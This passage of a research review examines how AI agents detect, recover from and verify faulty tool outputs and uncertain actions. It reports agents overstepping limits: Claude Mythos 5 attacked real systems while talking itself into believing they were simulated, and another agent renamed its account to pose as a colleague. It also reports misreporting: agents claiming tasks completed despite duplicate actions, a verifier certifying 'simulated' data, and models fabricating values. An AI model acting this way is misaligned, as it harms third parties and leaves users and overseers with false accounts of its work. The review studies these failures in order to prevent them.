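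*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. It did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer. In more than three in five of these recoveries (54.8% of judged runs), the agent never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed fluent false statements.

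These results look much better than the scores under misleading evidence, even though both studies used the same questions. The main difference is that one study corrupted a single observation and the other corrupted every search. After a single bad result, the next search can return correct information to replace it, even if the agent never notices the conflict. If the source remains bad, each new search adds more misleading evidence. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only the first search, Qwen2.5-7B kept 87% of its normal score, close to the recovery rate in the other study.

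The 87.5% is still a favourable figure because every run in that study had succeeded before the corruption, so the model was known to be able to answer the question. Silent recovery also leaves the false text in the history, where it may mislead the agent later in a longer task.

A simple model from Wang and colleagues shows why the chance of recovery matters so much over a long run. Suppose a run without an error picks one up with probability q at each step. At each step with an error, the agent recovers with probability r, and the error causes an irreversible failure with probability b. The chance that a given error ends in failure before the agent recovers is then

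P(failure | error) = b / (r + b)

With b = 0.05, every error eventually ends in failure if r is zero, but only one in six does if r is 0.25. With q = 0.03, raising r from zero to 0.25 increases the chance of finishing 100 steps without failure from about 0.1 to about 0.6. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. If a source stays bad, r stays close to zero for any belief that only that source could correct.

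Removing a bad result is also not enough if the agent has nothing to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that answered each query twice and passed on the result only if the two answers had enough words in common. When 70% of the results were corrupt, the filter blocked all the corrupt ones, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by only 5.9 points. Its success rate rose by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions it had answered correctly without evidence, but fell by 5.4 on the other 240. Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer few of the questions without evidence, lost 4.8 points overall. The filter also relied on the two answers being corrupted independently. If a service had a persistent fault, it would return the same wrong result twice, and the filter would pass it on.

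### Contrary evidence that agents do not use

The ICML study followed recoveries under controlled conditions, while Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The fault typically entered early, and its visible result appeared much later. In the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run.

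In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the history contained evidence against the false belief before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agents never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the belief that had caused the loop. The loop then returned in a different form.

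In a run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" on the company's user administration page, then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two observations in its history showed what had gone wrong.

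These figures show how false beliefs survive in failed runs, not how often agents correct them, because the sample contained only failed runs. The researchers also recorded only the fault whose consequences reached the failure. A fully corrected error could not meet this definition so, as expected, no response removed the wrong state. In 16 of the 29 runs from one system, a content filter stopped the agent that directed the others, and the harness produced a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those runs might have recovered had they continued.

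Tools also caused few of the failures. A fault in the tool interface caused seven, and a fault in the environment caused one. In 40 runs an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision, in 25 it made something up, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens to false beliefs in general than about those that come from a faulty tool.

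Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. In 88 of the runs, people had marked the decisive mistakes, and the starting points Claude chose were within one step of these in 59% of cases. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may do better.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act in simulated physical surroundings. They use the term "belief inertia" for the tendency to overlook feedback from the environment. Their remedy makes the agent write down what it expects an action to do, compare this with what it observes, and then update its beliefs. In their experiments, this raised success rates on three benchmarks.

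Making agents more willing to change their minds would not by itself solve the problem. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the willingness to revise that improves weak beliefs can also overwrite strong, correct ones. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) accordingly treats it as a distinct skill to decide whether information should change a belief, leave it unchanged, or be ignored.

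### Recovery in successful and failed runs

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied successful runs as well as failed ones. They collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The recovery rate was 55% in desktop and browser tasks on a simulated computer and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. Among the models used for the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

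Agents usually recovered quickly, in a median of two steps on the computer tasks and three on the web tasks, although one recovery took 78 steps. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem a step later and soon reopened the airline's site.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries (24%), the agent showed no sign of recognizing the error. This share is much smaller than in the ICML study, but the two studies define recognition differently. Duan and colleagues counted a targeted correction as recognition even if the agent never mentioned the error. The types of error also differed. A new search can replace a false fact without the agent noticing, whereas text in the wrong field usually stays there until the agent fixes it.

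The agents made most of these errors themselves, and the screen accurately showed the effects. The 52% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents recover when a tool returns false information.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The completion rate was thus no higher with partial recovery than with none, which is consistent with the view that one uncorrected error can make a task fail. But the runs with partial recovery may have been harder, because they must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

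### Restoring an earlier state

If an agent can't identify everything that depends on a false belief, the harness can restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) from before the belief arose. This removes every later conclusion, including the valid ones.

Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the false information had spread to state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent would not change. The researchers did not rerun the agents to test these estimates.

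It is also hard to know how far back to roll an agent. In 37 of the 88 runs with a human label, the fault began a median of three steps before the step that people had marked as the decisive mistake. In those runs, a harness that returned the agent to the marked step would have restored the wrong belief.

If the fault in the catalogue example persists and the harness returns the agent to the moment before its query, the agent will probably send the same query and get 120 again. To avoid this, the agent needs information about why it was restored, but a complete restore erases that information too.

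Restoring an agent also leaves its effects on the outside world in place. In the simulated company, the renamed account would have kept its new name. After a restore, an agent may repeat a payment because it no longer remembers making it. Payment services can normally recognize an exact copy of an earlier request, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request from scratch each time. A slightly different request may look like a new order.

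### When models took the real internet for a simulation

A false belief can also survive because the agent interprets new evidence as if the belief were true. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the internet connected.

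Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated while contrary evidence accumulated. When outside security companies reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It once wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", but talked itself out of the idea at the next step.

Anthropic showed each tool output from this run to separate copies of the same model, without the preceding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run didn't have to address it and didn't in 27% of steps. But in the remaining 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, so the history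 evidently changed how it interpreted the same evidence.

A second model, which Anthropic uses internally, did investigate whether the internet was real. After reasoning at length, it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had interpreted 31% of its evidence as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone interpreted 66% that way. The model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

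The model's recent work also seemed to weaken the effect of new information. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

Mythos 5 may not have held the belief it expressed. In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models said they believed. In one set of replays, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of cases, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs of a real system, but it continued about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that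 the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from carrying out its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated target in 22% of replays.

If the false belief had been the only cause, weakening it should have changed the model's behavior. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue its task. Correcting a false belief may therefore not be enough when an agent has a reason to keep it.

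## Observing the environment again

Re-perception means making a new observation of the environment rather than rereading or rethinking the old one. An agent that doubts the catalogue's count of 120 lung samples can reflect further on the count, or reread its history in case it misread the reply. It can also repeat the query, or send a different one, such as a count of human samples from all organs, and check whether the answer differs from the first as it should. Both queries add an observation to the history, but only the different one would expose the catalogue's fault, because the fault is persistent.

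Re-perception also differs from a blind retry, in which the agent repeats a call without checking what the earlier call did. A blind retry is harmless for a search but risky for a payment.

### When a second reading repeats the mistake

The value of a new observation depends on whether it can be wrong in the same way as the old one. Suppose a tool's readings are wrong 10% of the time. When the agent sends the same query again, a correct reading always repeats, and a wrong one repeats 60% of the time. If the second reading agrees with the first, the chance that both are wrong is

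P(wrong | same query agrees) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.0625

The second query has reduced the chance of error only from 10% to 6.25%. Now suppose the agent checks the first reading through a separate channel, such as another institute's records. This channel is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the first, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong value only 5% of the time. Then

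P(wrong | separate channel agrees) = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

When the two channels agree, the chance of error is 0.06%, about a hundredth of the risk after repeating the query. The second channel helps because it rarely makes the same mistake as the first, even though it is no more accurate.

The 60% depends on the kind of fault. If every fault clears before the second call, no wrong reading repeats, and agreement between the two readings rules out an error. If every fault persists, all wrong readings repeat, and agreement leaves the chance of error at 10%. An agent usually doesn't know whether faults will persist, which is a reason to prefer a separate channel when there is one.

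A separate channel also conflicts with the first reading more often than a repeated query does, 19% of the time in this example compared with 4%. The first reading is wrong in only about half of the conflicts between channels, so the agent needs a third source or has to tell the user that its sources conflict.

### Looking again compared with thinking again

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared observing the environment again with reconsidering the plan. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in a text simulation. At one point the harness showed it an outdated observation from two actions earlier. Four actions later, the researchers split the run into copies. In one copy the agent continued undisturbed, in another it looked around again, and in a third it reconsidered its plan without looking. Looking again raised the success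 rate by 13.4 percentage points, while reconsidering the plan raised it by 1.5.

The information in the new observation may not explain most of this gain. In another copy, the harness made the same query but hid the answer from the model, and success still rose by more than 10 points. Eight of the ten tasks rescued when the model saw the answer also succeeded when it was hidden. The agent had taken four actions since the outdated observation and seen their true results, so it probably had most of the information already. The extra step may have helped by interrupting an unproductive series of actions.

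Looking again can also do harm. Of 93 tasks that the agent completed without intervention, it failed six when made to take a second look immediately after a correct observation. In a separate set of 100 tasks, including some that the agent failed without intervention, unnecessary looks made no net difference. In the test that compared the two, unnecessary replanning did more harm than unnecessary looking (14.9 points against 9.0).

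Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict when observing the environment again would improve the outcome. Over 300 new runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% and never intervened when the observation was correct. A simpler detector of suspicious observations, set to intervene about as often, raised the rate by 2.0 percentage points. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

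### Actions whose outcome is unknown

After an agent tries to change something, it needs to know whether the change took place. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the service's reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the environment. The paper lists four cases in which the two may not match.

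| Case | What the agent sees | What happened | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | No reply in time | The service received the request and may have carried it out | Sending it again |
| Delayed visibility | A check that shows the old state | The change took effect, but the copy the agent read is out of date | Concluding that the action failed |
| Partial success | Often a success message | Only some of the changes took effect | Moving on to the next step |
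| Stale conflict | An error | Another process changed the record after the agent last read it | Resending a request based on the old record |

A stale conflict differs from the other three because the action really did fail. The agent needs to read the record again before it writes a new request.

An agent that doesn't check its own changes can destroy a user's files. In a July 2025 case recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1178*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, failed to create a folder but moved Gupta's files as if the folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files. (If the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new file name, so each file replaces the previous one.) The account rests on Gupta's report and a session log Gupta posted.

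Gupta blamed the agent's failure to check the file system after changing it. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, he argued that an agent should list a folder's contents after every command that changes the file system. A listing before the first move would have shown that the new folder was missing.

### Checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of ordinary code around the agent's tools, that checks the environment before it repeats a doubtful action. It relies on a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true of the environment if the action succeeded. The procedure works as follows:

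1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeat of the same request.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes it on.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then runs a verifier, which reads the environment and tests the postcondition without changing anything.
4. If the verifier returns "true", the wrapper reports success and doesn't retry.
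5. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again, as long as it has attempts left.
6. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.

The verifier can return "unknown" because the effect of an action may not be visible immediately. If it could return only "true" or "false", it might read an outdated copy, report that the action had failed and trigger a duplicate. The postcondition also has to be complete. When the agent records an invoice, the verifier checks that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. If it checked only for the row, a half-finished entry would pass. Someone has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, because the wrapper can't derive it from the call.

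When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it returns "failure", even if the last check was inconclusive. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends keeping "unknown" as an explicit result, or handing the task over, when the evidence doesn't show whether the action succeeded. This is safer because a user who reads "failure" may repeat the action by hand.

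Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The table gives the percentage of runs with duplicate actions, first without the wrapper and then, after the arrow, with it.

| Fault level | Customer task | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
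| Low | 20 → 0 | 32 → 0 |
| Medium | 44 → 16 | 52 → 16 |
| High | 72 → 20 | 76 → 20 |

At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, the success rate was at least 96% in every condition, with or without the wrapper. An evaluation of only the final result would have missed most of the duplicate invoices.

Another experiment on the customer task removed parts of the method. An agent that always retried succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method. Surprisingly, checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method, even though an agent that never retries can't complete an action that really failed. The experiment is too small to show that retries are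 useless, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from not repeating actions that had already succeeded.

The comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the key, so the 72% is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents duplicate actions. Each figure in the table comes from only 25 runs. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but for the customer task their p-values at the low and medium fault levels are 0.050 and 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

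### When the request is still on its way

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and instructed them to perform every action exactly once. When a service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost, six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of cases.

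The results were very different when the request was still in progress. In these episodes the agent received a timeout, but the service carried out the request 90 seconds after it was sent. If the agent checked before then, found nothing and sent the request again, both requests took effect. The frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%.

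Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. The proof extends the earlier argument about two worlds with the same history to actions. In one world the service has lost the request and will never carry it out, and in the other the request is only delayed. An agent that reliably completes the task in the first world must resend the request at some point, say within ten minutes. If the delay in the second world is longer than that, every check before the resend gives the same result in both worlds. The agent therefore resends the request in the second world too, and the service carries it out twice.

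Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, reach a similar conclusion about the reply "not found". It can mean that the original request ended without any effect, that it is still running, or that it took effect but the change isn't visible yet. In the last two cases, a new request without a key creates a duplicate. They argue that a retry is justified only if a key prevents a second effect or reliable evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

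The agents in Li's experiment rarely detected their duplicate actions. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Many software libraries repeat a failed request without informing the program that called them. When Li added a layer that does this, the share of tasks completed without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer repeated requests before the model could check anything.

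### Why idempotency keys can fail

If a service supports idempotency keys, it carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can then resend safely even while the first request is still in progress. In Li's native setting, only billing and one social network accepted keys. When Li extended them to every action that needed one, four models attached a key in 98% of episodes without being told to. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests, and from 74% to 7% when the network had delivered one request twice, which no later check can undo.

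The protection depends on the retry using the same key as the first request. In 432 cases the agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, so the service couldn't match the retry to it, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

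Keys that the harness computes can fail in a similar way. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and different texts almost always get different codes. Suppose a message to a customer begins "Welcome to our service", the confirmation gets lost, and the model writes "Welcome aboard" on its second attempt. If the harness recomputes the key, the new content changes it, and the customer gets both messages. A retry in the next time window would also get a new key. Conversely, if a user wants two identical orders within one window, the service may ignore the second as a repeat.

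Li suggests that the harness should keep one key for each intended action and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. *RetryBench* gives another reason not to leave the choice to the model. When the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and stated the rules clearly, the model used the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, the model used the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, always used the valid key.

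### Agents that look at screens

An agent that operates a phone or a desktop computer can check its actions by looking at the screen afterwards. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent called VeriGUI to predict the effect of each action and compare the prediction with the next screen. They tested it on cases in which the history recorded an action but the screen hadn't changed. The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, chose a correct next action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 21.9% for GPT-5.1.

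GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in only 11.0% of cases, compared with 15.6% for VeriGUI. It usually tried a different action, but rarely the right one. Part of the reason may be that it struggles to locate the right spot on the screen, a task on which it scored only 30.0% in ordinary steps. Training a smaller version of VeriGUI on successful runs alone lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. When simulated failures made up 30% of the training examples, the rate rose to 45.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.1%.

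VeriGUI's training and this test both assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, but a click on the wrong button may open the wrong page. Conversely, *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) warns its model that a correct click may change nothing visible, for example when the user picks a colour before drawing. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares the screens before and after each click, would label that click invalid. *EchoPath* (2026) uses four verdicts instead of two: the step succeeded, made progress, is pending or is blocked. "Pending" serves much the same purpose as "unknown" in the verifier of Mansoor and colleagues, since a page that is still loading doesn't show whether the click worked.

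Some tools return a new observation after each action. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness sends a click or keystroke only if it can bring the intended window to the front. It then returns a success mark and a screenshot of the window taken 0.8 seconds later. The mark shows only that the input reached the window, so the model must judge from the screenshot whether the input had the desired effect. To check saved work, the agent can read the file from the disk, because the application may display something different from what it saved. The file is a partly separate channel in the sense of the calculation above.

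With Claude Opus 5, this system completed 93.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work. Removing the mark, the new picture and the check that the window was in front lost only 2 of 49 tasks, and neither loss came from a missing check. The agent made up for the missing pictures by requesting them separately. On tasks with the image editor GIMP, these requests rose from 61 to 195, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. A capable model may therefore check its work whether or not the harness helps, so a better harness mainly makes the checking cheaper.

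### Images and physical scenes

Other agents look again by enlarging part of an image. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that can request such a close-up. In one experiment, they replaced every requested close-up with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table gives the results, in percent, for five of the models on one benchmark of visual details.

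| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with true close-ups | Correct with false close-ups | Runs that reached the call limit with false close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |

The first three models often noticed in their reasoning that the close-up didn't match their request. They then asked for another, and in at least half of their runs they kept asking until they had no calls left. Every close-up was false, so asking again couldn't help. The models still had the original image, and without the tool they answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but they didn't fall back on it.

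When the researchers forced these models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly, so the false images had probably also misled them or deprived them of useful detail. DeepEyes and Thyme were hardly affected by the false images, but they also gained little or nothing from true close-ups. This suggests that they mostly ignored what the tool returned, rather than that they were good at recognizing false images.

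A new observation also helps only if the model reads it correctly. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's o1 chose the moves of a robot arm on a mechanical puzzle with four interlocking parts. The robot took a new picture before every move. With ordinary colour pictures, the model misjudged on average 21.7% of the changes its moves had caused. With an exact text description of the puzzle's state, it still misjudged 4.9%.

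More accurate observations did not lead to better results. The model solved 80% of the puzzles in both conditions, but reached that level after 11 moves with pictures and 15 with the exact text. In a simulation with GPT-4o, reversing the reported outcome of 40% of moves nearly tripled the success rate from a baseline of 23.3%. The agents tended to repeat the same series of moves, and false reports were associated with fewer such loops. The robot experiment had only ten trials per condition, but its results resemble those of Xiao and colleagues, where an extra observation helped even when the harness hid its content from the agent. In both cases, some of the benefit may have come from interrupting an unproductive routine. A higher success rate after an extra observation is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything from it.

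### What another look costs

Every check takes time and computation. VeriGUI's smaller version needed 1.85 seconds per step, compared with 1.06 for the model it was based on, though whole runs took only 26% longer because the agent got stuck less often. An agent can use fewer checks by concentrating them where a mistake would be permanent. Wang and colleagues' system distinguishes actions that read from actions that write. It lets a small model read freely and has a stronger one review its work just before the first write, because the agent can still undo the steps before that point but not the write itself.

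The time an agent spends waiting can matter more than the computation it uses. If a service carries out every request within two minutes or not at all, an agent can wait two minutes, check once and rely on the result. Few services document such a limit. Li compared waiting against using idempotency keys in two settings. Every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds in the first setting, while the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours in the second. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without a duplicate and the average simulated time per task.

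| Method | 90-second delay | Minutes | Variable delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43 | 3.2 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | not tested | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys for every write | 91 | 0.9 | 92 | 0.9 |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting left fewer duplicates than using keys, because agents sometimes left out a key or changed it. With variable delays, even waiting an hour left more duplicates than using keys.

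Checks can also return stale data. Search indexes and lists of sent messages often lag behind the actual state, by two or three minutes in Li's services. When a confirmation was lost and the agent checked before resending, it still produced a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the data were delayed, compared with 0.8% if they were current.

Across all the faults in which a request took effect but the agent received an error, frontier models duplicated 31% of the actions they could check only against delayed data, compared with 13% of those they couldn't check at all. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation always knew the answer and replied within 15 minutes. The lower duplication rate therefore depends on having someone reliable to ask.

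Telling a model that the outcome will be checked can have a similar effect. Li tested a protective layer with a message informing the model that the layer would verify the outcome before allowing an identical retry. When requests were delayed, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes with this layer, down from 12% without it. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check couldn't detect a request that was still on its way.

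## Checking results and deciding who acts on a failed check

A harness can check whether an action took effect, and it can also check what the agent reads, such as a count or a price, before the agent uses it. Researchers call all of this verification, a word that covers three separate things. Evidence is an observation that shows that a result is wrong. Permission is an instruction that allows the agent to answer that it doesn't know. Enforcement means that the harness, not the model, controls what happens to a result that fails a check.

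Permission to question a result, evidence about whether it is right, and the power to block it can each exist without the others. An agent that only has permission has no reason to doubt a count of 120 lung samples, because the number looks normal. If it has evidence but no permission, it may read a warning about the count and still report 120. A harness that can block results but has no evidence can only guess which ones to block.

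### A test that the wrong count fails

An invariant is a property that every correct result must satisfy, so a violation proves that something is wrong. Dip and colleagues use one that applies to counts. Let F be the list of conditions in the agent's query, C the last of them, and F′ the list without C. Every record that meets F′ either meets C or doesn't, so a correct service must satisfy

N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′)

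where N is the count that the service returns. The agent has already asked for N(F), and the harness sends the other two queries itself.

In the catalogue example, F is "human and lung", and the service ignores the organ filter. It returns 120 for human lung samples, 120 for human samples that are not from lung, and 120 for all human samples. The first two counts do not add up to the third, so the test fails. In the second world, the catalogue holds 200 human samples, 120 of them from lung. The service returns 120, 80 and 200, and the test passes. Because the first query returns 120 in both worlds, the agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning alone and needs the other two queries.

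The service might also ignore a condition earlier in the list, so the harness repeats the test with each condition, using two extra queries each time. Dip and colleagues adapted the idea from software testing, where engineers use similar relations to find bugs in database programs.

A count can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose the service matches any label that begins with "lung" and so also counts six samples labelled "lung lymph node". It then returns 36 for lung, 84 for the rest and 120 in total, which adds up. A service that gives consistent false answers to every query can also pass. When Dip and colleagues built one, the test caught only 2.8% of its answers. The test also can't reveal a condition that the agent forgot to include.

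Conversely, the test can fail when the service handles the agent's query correctly but mishandles one of the other two. If the service applies the organ filter correctly but ignores the word "not", it returns 30, 30 and 120, and the test fails although 30 is the right answer. The test can also fail because some records have no organ entered or because the total changes between queries.

### Separating evidence, permission and enforcement

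Dip and colleagues built this test into a harness called SilentGuard. When a count fails, the harness sends the request again. If the new count also fails, it removes the number from the reply and instructs the agent to query in another way or answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent reports an unchecked number anyway, the harness rejects the answer. It does this at most twice, then answers "cannot be determined" itself.

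The main experiment used 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records. The researchers injected six kinds of persistent silent fault into the service, such as dropping the last filter, reading "and" as "or", or never reporting more than five records. The table gives average percentages over seven open-weight models. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a fault.

| Setup | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Correct when there was no fault |
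|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Permission to abstain, no evidence | 73.3 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 86.1 |
| Warning after a failed test | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Harness withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

Permission alone and a warning alone each had almost no effect. The agents noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still reported the count. Combining permission with the warning had a large effect that varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave a wrong answer in more than 4% of runs.

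A second comparison independently varied whether a judge, a language model that reviewed each result, saw the outcomes of the extra queries and whether its verdict was binding or only advice to the agent. Making the verdict binding substantially reduced wrong answers only when the judge saw those outcomes. In that case, the share of runs with wrong answers fell from 71.2% with advice to 6.1% with a binding verdict. When the judge did not see the outcomes, the share was 71.7% with advice and 70.8% with a binding verdict.

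In SilentGuard, the note that replaces the count also permits the agent to abstain, so SilentGuard does not test enforcement alone. Hiding the number also matters. In a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these came from agents that kept rewriting the query until a different one passed the test, then reported its count.

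Permission to report a failure can be enough when the failure is visible in the tool's reply. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool replies that could not answer the question, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!" or a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". With ordinary instructions, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model stated a value the reply did not support or invented a policy that prevented it from answering. When the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering, the rate fell to 0.87%. Of 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for handling a tool failure. The added sentence is easy to include and worth having,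 but it would not help with the catalogue, where the model would see a normal count and write "OK".

### Stronger models

Dip and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three OpenAI models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of wrong counts under silent faults, followed by the percentage of correct counts when there was no fault.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
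|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 89.4 / 98.6 | 62.3 / 93.1 | 59.0 / 84.7 |
| Model runs the test itself | 2.5 / 29.2 | 3.9 / 15.3 | 6.9 / 16.7 |
| Warning | 11.3 / 77.8 | 53.9 / 68.1 | 63.2 / 69.4 |
| Warning and permission | 2.3 / 86.1 | 35.9 / 76.4 | 45.1 / 73.6 |
| SilentGuard | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 98.6 | 1.4 / 95.8 |

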